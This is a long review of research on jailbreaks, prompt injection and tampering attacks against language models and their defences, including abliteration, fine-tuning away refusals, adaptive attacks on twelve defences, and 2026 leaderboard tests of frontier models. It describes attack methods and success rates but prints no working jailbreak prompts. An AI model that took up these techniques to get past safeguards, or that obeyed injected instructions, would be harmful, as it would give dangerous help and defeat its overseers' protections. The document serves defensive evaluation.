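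The scoring favored the attacker because Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. When they used a single version chosen in advance on other requests, the success rate was still 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. But TAR's resistance seems to depend heavily on the details of the experiment. In a later test in the same paper, with the same type of model and the same set of requests, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time.

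Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the attacks used in training. Combined with TAR, this lowered the success rate of abliteration from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from about 50% to 43%. On a small Gemma model with no other defences, the same training lowered abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model also began refusing 11% of harmless requests. They conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing the harmful knowledge, because a defence that only preserves refusals leaves that knowledge available to new kinds of attack.

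### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead tried never teaching the model the dangerous material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text they had filtered to remove documents related to biological threats.

Their filter worked in two stages. A quick word search passed every document with fewer than two terms from a list of biological vocabulary, which was more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then identified which of the rest were actually about the unwanted subjects. Together, the stages used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The team also tried a cruder version that removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data, including many harmless documents.

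Both versions of the filter made the models much worse at answering questions about biological threats, with no visible loss in reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breakers.

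The attack's 300 million tokens are still very few compared with the 550 billion used to pretrain the models, which is about 1,800 times as many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be the greater obstacle for an attacker. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts. The collection they used contains 24,453 specialist documents, and its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on the wider project. That figure also covers test questions and other subjects, so it overstates the cost of collecting the biology texts. Genuinely dangerous material could be harder to find than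 these research texts, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

The main weakness of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied in the prompt. Filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the team gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breakers made models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who already has the right passage needs less help, but a model can still save a novice a lot of work by finding, explaining and combining information from many papers. The multiple-choice questions in these tests don't measure that kind of help.

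The same weakness can be useful when a model runs on a provider's servers. The provider could give vetted scientists access to a library of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory without having that knowledge in its weights.

Filtering also works better for some kinds of harm than others. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts that appear in only a few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Filtering may be particularly difficult for cybersecurity because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

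The evidence also comes from small models that had not been trained to hold conversations, and it is unclear how well data filtering works on the most capable models. Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Developers rarely publish enough about their filters to explain why some work and others fail.

### What each kind of attack costs

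Getting a model to give an answer it refuses takes much less effort than teaching it something it never learned. The table compares the main options using the figures above and the training time that Murphy and colleagues reported for open-weight models. The effort required depends on the size of the model, and most of the studies used small ones.

| Attack | Materials | Computing or fees |
|---|---|---|
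| Remove refusals through a provider's fine-tuning service | About 100 harmful examples | About $50 a job |
| Remove refusals from an open-weight model by fine-tuning | As few as 10 harmful examples | About 15 minutes on high-end chips |
| Remove refusals by abliteration | 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests | No training |
| Teach knowledge that filtering removed | Probably more than 300 million tokens of specialist text | More than 34 chip-hours |
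| Supply the missing knowledge in the prompt | The relevant documents | No training |

Many attackers would not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already in circulation. Once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals and published the result, anyone else can download it. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore mainly stop people who don't look for a modified version.

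Someone could likewise train missing knowledge back into a model and share the weights. But the first person to do so would need the specialist text and a way to check that the model had learned it correctly. Removing refusals is easier to check, because the attacker can see at once whether the model complies.

### Judging a release as if its safeguards were gone

A determined user can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so a developer can assume that someone will and estimate how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, using a method that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Besides removing refusals, they tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating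 threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

OpenAI reported that the resulting models performed worse than o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what an attacker could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

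If resistance means preventing harm, this approach fits better than a test of refusals does. It doesn't depend on a safeguard lasting, and it covers attackers who add abilities as well as those who remove restrictions. Murphy and colleagues recommend a similar standard for any model that customers can fine-tune, including closed ones. They say that before offering fine-tuning, the company should show that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed.

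The conclusion depends on how well the developer imitated an attacker. A stronger training method, better data or new software tools could make the same model more dangerous after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. By early 2026, people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month. The comparison with existing open-weight models also allows the total risk to keep growing, because each release can pass if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

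Few developers publish tests of whether their safeguards survive changes to the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which provides tools for measuring what models can do once their safeguards are removed, found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were testing this comprehensively. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. They recommend releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how a limited group uses and modifies a model while they can still change course.

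Passing such a test will become harder as models improve. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, some open-weight models probably became as capable in 2026 as the closed models to which several companies added weapons-related safeguards in 2025. The developers of those open-weight models would no longer be able to rely on the argument OpenAI used for gpt-oss.

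## Why have so many robustness claims failed when retested?

TAR is one of many defences that looked strong in their inventors' tests but failed when others tested them. Typically, the paper that introduces a defence reports that few attacks succeed, but the success rate rises sharply once somebody designs an attack for that defence. Defences for image classifiers were already failing this way years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot.

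### What happened to image classifiers

A classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. An attacker finds such a change by using gradients to work out which way to nudge each pixel, adjusting the pixels slightly, and repeating. By 2018, researchers had published many defences that seemed to stop this search.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine of these defences, all from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradients useless, which stopped the standard search but left the classifier easy to fool. Some added a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The researchers kept this step when they ran the classifier but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they calculated gradients. For defences that changed the image at random, they averaged the gradients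 over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up better: one version still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, and the retest did not contradict its inventors' claims.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is too weak. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. Such an attack could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so any failure means something is wrong with the attack.

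In response to the criticism, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Almost no defence papers included them in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then retested 13 recent defences and got past all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Every defence team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

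Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive evaluation, because each defence needs an attack built around its own weak points. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no image defence yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to work on large models.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that research on language models largely went back to the older, weaker kind of test. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Two of the defences target jailbreaks and the team tested the other ten against prompt injection, so the results provide less evidence about jailbreaks.

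The defences work in four ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers.
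- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading a suspicious text.

Nasr and colleagues used four methods of attack and chose the ones most likely to work against each defence. The first was gradient search. In the second, they gave a language model a description of the defence and trained it by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. In the third, an evolutionary search, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for a share of $20,000.

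The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. It also beat StruQ in every case tested. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks, but the evolutionary search reached 96%. Even with Data Sentinel in place, the trained attacker could switch the model to a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

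The table covers the other seven defences. In these tests, an AI agent did office and travel tasks while reading data that contained hostile instructions. The attack columns show the share of 80 scenarios in which the agent carried out those instructions. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks it completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Evolutionary search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
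|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a researcher who used only that attack could have added a useless defence and reported a perfect score.

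People did better than the search. In each of 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual succeeded in 75%. But most individual submissions failed, so a defence can stop almost every attempt and still be broken when many people attack it. In the challenge that used MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six models, under a stricter rule that also required the agent to finish the user's own task.

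### Why old jailbreaks make poor tests

A published set of jailbreaks contains prompts that worked on some model in the past, and developers have often trained newer models and defences on the same prompts or similar ones. Good results may then show only that a model has learned to recognise those prompts. Doing well on familiar cases is still partly useful in most of machine learning, but it is less useful in security because attackers look for unfamiliar ones.

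A fixed set can still help a developer notice that an update has made a model worse. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a draft benchmark of this kind from MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks. It asks a model the same questions with and without well-known jailbreaks, and reports

resilience gap = share of safe answers without jailbreaks − share of safe answers with them.

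A small gap does not mean a model is safe. A model that falls from 99% safe answers to 89% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 60% to 58% has a gap of 2 points but is far less safe. The benchmark therefore also grades the two results separately. Its questions come from a practice set that developers can use, which makes it easier to score well without real improvement. Goel and colleagues describe results from the underlying safety benchmark as indicators, "not guarantees".

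### The circuit-breaker retest

The original tests of circuit breakers were fairly demanding. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* included attacks that directly manipulate a model's internal activity, and the researchers checked the automated judge's decisions by hand. One attack adjusted the numbers that represent the input, and the adjusted numbers didn't have to correspond to real words. It succeeded on 15.7% of harmful requests against a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 9.6% against a Llama model with 8 billion.

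Schwinn and his colleague Simon Geisler found these rates suspiciously low. The attack could change the numbers by any amount, so by the reasoning from image research it should always have succeeded. They changed the method for updating the numbers and started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. The success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama. They then collected 20 answers to each request during the search, and the attack succeeded on every request, even though they had not tuned any settings.

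Some of that last increase comes from allowing the attack 20 attempts. This is reasonable if a real attacker could also keep trying, but it makes the 100% figure hard to compare with the original ones. The same attack also broke three ordinary models every time, so the results don't show whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder.

It also requires the model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The later attack on circuit breakers by Nasr and colleagues is more relevant to those customers because it consisted of ordinary text. But the attacker could see the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, which many providers don't reveal.

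### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield flags a prompt only if it finds two strong signals inside the model, one associated with harmful topics and the other with jailbreaks. Its developers reported that adaptive gradient attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3-8B. However, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the developers did not describe the objective of these attacks in detail or publish the code for them.

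Derya and Sunar built their own attack on JBShield in stages, each time searching for a string to attach to 100 harmful requests. Strings that only suppressed the model's refusal direction rarely worked, because JBShield caught nearly all of them. The final version also suppressed the harmful-topic signal. JBShield flags a request only when it detects both that signal and the jailbreak signal, so it flagged nothing, even though the jailbreak signal stayed strong every time. The attack succeeded 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector, and 30.7% of the time when JBShield also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it behave safely.

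These rates leave out 12 requests for which the search produced no usable string. Counting all 100, the final attack succeeded on 47. An earlier, simpler version that targeted only the harmful-topic signal also succeeded on 47. Its reported rate was lower, at 50%, because that rate left out only six requests.

The two researchers then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's activity matches the refusal direction at three layers and for each of the last five tokens of the prompt, giving 15 numbers. It compares these with the usual pattern for plain harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones:

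score = min(distance from harmless pattern, distance from harmful pattern).

The distance accounts for how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. A high score means the prompt resembles neither group, which suggests someone has tampered with it. Plain harmful requests get a low score, so the model still has to refuse those itself.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attacks on JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked, and their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests. Attackers have difficulty doing better because suppressing refusal tends to move the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern.

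That attack averaged about 515 search steps, which is 13 times as many as the one on JBShield but close to the 500 that Nasr and colleagues give as the usual number for this kind of gradient search. The search stopped at 600 steps, so an attacker who allowed more steps might have done better.

A greater weakness is that RTV detected only 58% of prompts that another language model had rewritten to sound natural, compared with 77% for JBShield. An attacker could use such prompts instead of gibberish. Derya and Sunar tested RTV on one model, and their results include no attacks on it by anyone else. RTV has passed a better test than JBShield had, but outsiders still need to try to break it.

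### How scoring errors distort the results

Some results are wrong because of the judge, not the attack. Many academic studies have counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer begins agreeably. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains models to give "safe completions", which respond to a request without the dangerous part. Someone who asks how to make explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture, which a judge that looks only at the opening would count as a successful attack. FAR.AI instead checks whether the model really complied, whether the answer served the attacker's goal, and how many points it covered on a checklist for that goal.

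Judges also miss successes. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers that their judge had marked harmful and found one mistake. Among 20 that it had marked harmless, they found three. These samples are small, but they show how errors can flatter a strong defence. If the same error rates applied to a study that reported 10% attack success, the true rate would be

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23%.

If the study reported 90%, the true rate would be 87%. Missed successes matter most when a defence looks good, because many attacks are then counted as failures, and some of those may have succeeded.

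A judge can also be strict by design. Goel and colleagues set theirs to avoid marking harmful answers as safe, which is sensible for a safety check but can make attacks look more successful than they are.

Automated attackers can exploit a judge's mistakes too. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker found that repeating a string many times earned a high score, because language models tend to repeat what they have just read. This revealed nothing about StruQ, so the team checked all its successful attacks by hand.

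### Are jailbroken answers worse?

Even a careful judge may not know whether an answer is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned some models to refuse all mathematics or biology questions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded arithmetic problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which triggered its existing refusals. To check that the odd wording alone wasn't confusing the model, they also made versions about subjects such as unicorns.

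They then jailbroke the models and measured

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy,

counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. An attack called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, reduced that accuracy by up to 91% in relative terms, which would leave about 8%. Other attacks, including fine-tuning and filling the prompt with examples of the model complying, barely reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers to more than 99% of the problems but reduced accuracy by up to 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell, and larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

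Newer models lose much less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

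Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used codes, and much of the improvement came from stronger models decoding them better. None of the 28 used another model to rewrite the prompt, the method with the highest tax in the 2025 study, so the new results don't show whether that tax has fallen.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance somewhat on harder work. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent on a longer task, a smaller set of jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. A long weapons project may be more like that task than like an exam.

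But the strongest attack, the UK AI Security Institute's automated Boundary Point Jailbreaking, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It adds a string that confuses the classifier but leaves the question readable. In a separate test with 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's classifier failed to block between 92% and 100% of the exchanges, depending on the model. The attacker may not have gotten useful answers every time, because an exchange could count as unblocked even if the model itself refused.

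Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. They tested only Anthropic's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past the company's current classifiers. Still, a developer who wants to rely on this loss of capability would need to measure it for the particular model, attack and task.

### What defenders can say in reply

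Several of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers or a few lines of extra instructions. A large provider would combine several layers and watch for suspicious accounts, so breaking a research prototype doesn't show that a commercial system would fail. But one of the 12, Model Armor, is a commercial product, and the team reports that its attacks also worked against several detectors combined.

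The study doesn't show that every known defence against prompt injection fails, because the team left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The team excluded them because its attacks were bound to fail in most of the test scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful.

Defenders can also object that adaptive tests give attackers too much information. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the separate classifiers, their search received each classifier's confidence score, which a real service could hide. How much this information helps an attacker depends on the defence. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing how it works, yet on Llama 3.3 70B the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know the design, because designs leak and a provider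 can't easily replace a leaked one.

The best objection is that Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to break, and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. A defence that fails this test could still be worth having if it makes attacks much harder. Their results suggest that these defences mostly did not. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, which also almost halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The researchers see some value in classifiers like PIGuard for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

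Gleave is more optimistic about the best commercial systems. He spent a decade doubting that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but now thinks that defenders with the right technology have the advantage when attackers want detailed help over a long conversation. An attack on an image classifier can succeed by fooling it once with a tiny change, whereas a language model has to understand the harmful goal and keep working on it for thousands of words, which gives monitors many chances to notice. It is therefore plausible that language models are easier to defend than image classifiers, but FAR.AI's leaderboard is limited evidence for this because it leaves out adaptive attacks.

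### A checklist for robustness claims

- Did the testers design an attack for this defence, or reuse attacks built for something else?
- Does the same attack work when the defence is switched off? If not, its failure shows nothing about the defence.
- What could the attacker see and change, and would a real attacker have that access?
- What is the success rate a share of, how many tries did each request get, and when did the search stop?
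- How often did the judge wrongly count a success, and how often did it miss one?
- Did anyone check that the jailbroken answers were correct and useful?
- How many harmless requests or ordinary tasks did the defence spoil?
- Has anyone besides the inventors tried to break it, with enough detail and access to do so properly?

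## How hard are the leading models to break in 2026?

Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack in one large test in 2026 and gave hundreds of harmful answers in another. The first test checked whether any single method would unlock most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, and used only attacks fixed in advance. The second counted individual harmful answers on a much wider range of subjects, and some of its attacks could be adjusted in response to the model's refusals. The two results are compatible, but they apply to different kinds of attacker.

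### The same attacks on four companies' models

For FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of them place the harmful request inside something else, such as a story or an unfinished document. The other 44 change the request or add to it, for example with a false claim of authority, an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested only 1,500 combinations, of which 1,000 were random and 500 came from an expert.

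The team tested whether the attacks could get harmful answers to 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with little or no legitimate use, and half were plainer requests that revealed a harmful purpose. To save money, the team filtered the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

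Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's 500, 385 (77%) were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Plain requests would not have revealed these differences. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Fable 5 on none.

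Some providers block a request before the model starts to answer. Fable 5's API blocked every plain request in all five domains. The table shows how often the Gemini and Grok APIs blocked the technical requests, and how much Timm and colleagues estimate an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by trying combinations at random.

| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of a jailbreak | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost of a jailbreak |
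|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 97% | None found (over $14,200) | 81% | None found (over $14,200) |
| Chemistry | 3% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 3% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

Biology was the only domain in which both interfaces blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak. This suggests that even the two companies with weaker safeguards had put real work into biology. Grok also improved in biology between versions, with ten universal jailbreaks in the expert's set for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

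Blocking some plain requests doesn't guarantee that a model is hard to break, since chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok despite a 39% block rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked only 3% of the technical chemistry requests, so the model's resistance in chemistry must come mostly from its own refusals or from checks on its answers.

The costs in the table are higher than FAR.AI's headline figures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal cyberattack jailbreak for Grok at $24, while the table lists $206. The $24 figure is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The $206 figure counts near-identical jailbreaks as one discovery and includes the cost of checking that a jailbreak works reliably.

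### How firm are the leaderboard's results?

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The automated judge missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks overall, and a third of those in biology. Of the 206 sampled answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that the judge had marked as failures, 58 were successes. At that rate, a combination that the judge scored at 68% would have worked on about 75% of requests, enough to count as universal.

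The check was less informative about the stronger models. People read 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks. That is consistent with the zeros for later models from the same companies, but without any successes in the sample, nobody could measure how often the judge misses one on those models.

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He is right that the leaderboard doesn't measure severity well. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would help an attacker. Still, differences in severity don't explain why the same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none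 for two of its competitors.

The leaderboard results also apply only to the models as they were when tested. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026, about two weeks after the model returned from a government restriction over a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic had since addressed the jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in early August. The July result doesn't show whether the narrower biology classifier is as hard to get past as the earlier one.

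The most important omission is adaptive attacks. A result of zero therefore means that a large set of common tricks failed. Whether we can infer more depends on how well the sample covers the attacks people would really use.

### Attacks that react to refusals

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used adaptive attacks and tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The requests covered ten categories, including hate speech, copyright infringement, cybersecurity and child safety. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I).

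An open-weight model with its refusals removed played the attacker, using four methods:

- Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role play.
- Persuasion, in which the attacker rewrites the request once to make it more convincing, without seeing any reply.
- Refinement, in which the attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the request to overcome it.
- Tree search, in which the attacker tries several versions at once and develops the most promising ones.

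Five models from five companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges rated harmful. Only 15.5% of the refinement attack's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 met this threshold.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. An attempt is one attack on one request, even if the attack uses a tree of prompts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
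|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Franco also used refinement on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with success rates of 7.66% and 4.70%. However, a software fault stopped the Fable 5 run halfway through the categories. In the tree searches, about half of the successes against each Fable model came at the first step, so an attacker did not need much persistence.

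Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. It gave a harmful answer in 8.19% of the attempts common to all three models, three times the rate for Fable 5. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and with a newer attacker model, so part of the difference may come from a better attacker. The program that scored prompts during the tree search had also changed.

Franco gives three reasons to think that Fable 5.1 really is weaker. First, the two attacker models are related and similar in size. Second, tree search succeeded less often on child safety against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5 (5.5% versus 10.2%), and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer. Third, a stronger attacker should raise success rates by a similar factor for every method, but the rate rose about 18-fold for persuasion and less than twofold for tree search.

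The last argument is the weakest. In a persuasion attack, the attacker gets only one chance to write a good prompt, so the quality of the writing may matter more than in a tree search, where later versions can make up for a poor start. Franco has not run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question, and defends only the direction of the change, not its size.

Fable 5 also did better partly because it often returned no text. It returned some text in 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded at similar rates against all three models, with 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Persuasion still succeeded at different rates, with 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. An attacker gets nothing from an empty reply, so the rates across all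 attempts better reflect what an attacker would face. The adjusted rates suggest that Fable 5 was no better than Opus 4.8 at resisting tree search when it returned text.

The ranking depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three however many judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but much better when all five judges had to agree (1.37% compared with 4.11%). One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the answers it reviewed, while each of the others confirmed at least 58%.

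Each model also had its own weak subjects. On phishing and ransomware, attacks succeeded in 26.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 but almost never against either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded, and Fable 5 was weakest on misinformation, at 21.7%. An average over all subjects is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe for a particular use.

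### What expert teams find

The UK AI Security Institute tests models with skilled people who adapt their attacks. By December 2025 they had got past the safeguards of every system they had tested. This took ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another released six months later, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

An outsider would probably need longer than the institute did. For one round of tests on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute's team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of their restrictions, and its internal rules on biology. The team could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it could switch off some defences so that it could beat the layers one at a time. But an outsider who gets a jailbreak from somebody else doesn't need to spend time searching for one.

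The institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, but FAR.AI found none in a later test. Stronger methods may also explain this difference. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's defences against universal jailbreaks found through intensive automated red-teaming, so a search with stronger tools had evidently found some.

### How Fable 5 can pass one test and fail another

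The studies seem to conflict over Fable 5 mostly because they count different things as a success. Franco's attacker wrote new prompts for each request, so a success shows only that the model answered that request. FAR.AI required the same combination to work on most requests in a domain.

A model can fail the first kind of test fairly often and still show no universal jailbreaks. Suppose that each of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations worked on a random 8.19% of requests, the rate for Fable 5.1 in Franco's study. Testing each combination in five domains gives 7,500 chances to pass the first stage, which requires working on at least four of eight requests. About 18 would pass by luck. Almost certainly none of those would then work on half of the next 24 requests, so FAR.AI would report no universal jailbreaks.

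The individual rate matters more when an attacker wants one misleading article or one phishing email. If the attacker needs dozens of correct answers to make a weapon, the absence of a universal jailbreak is more important, because they would have to find a new jailbreak at almost every step.

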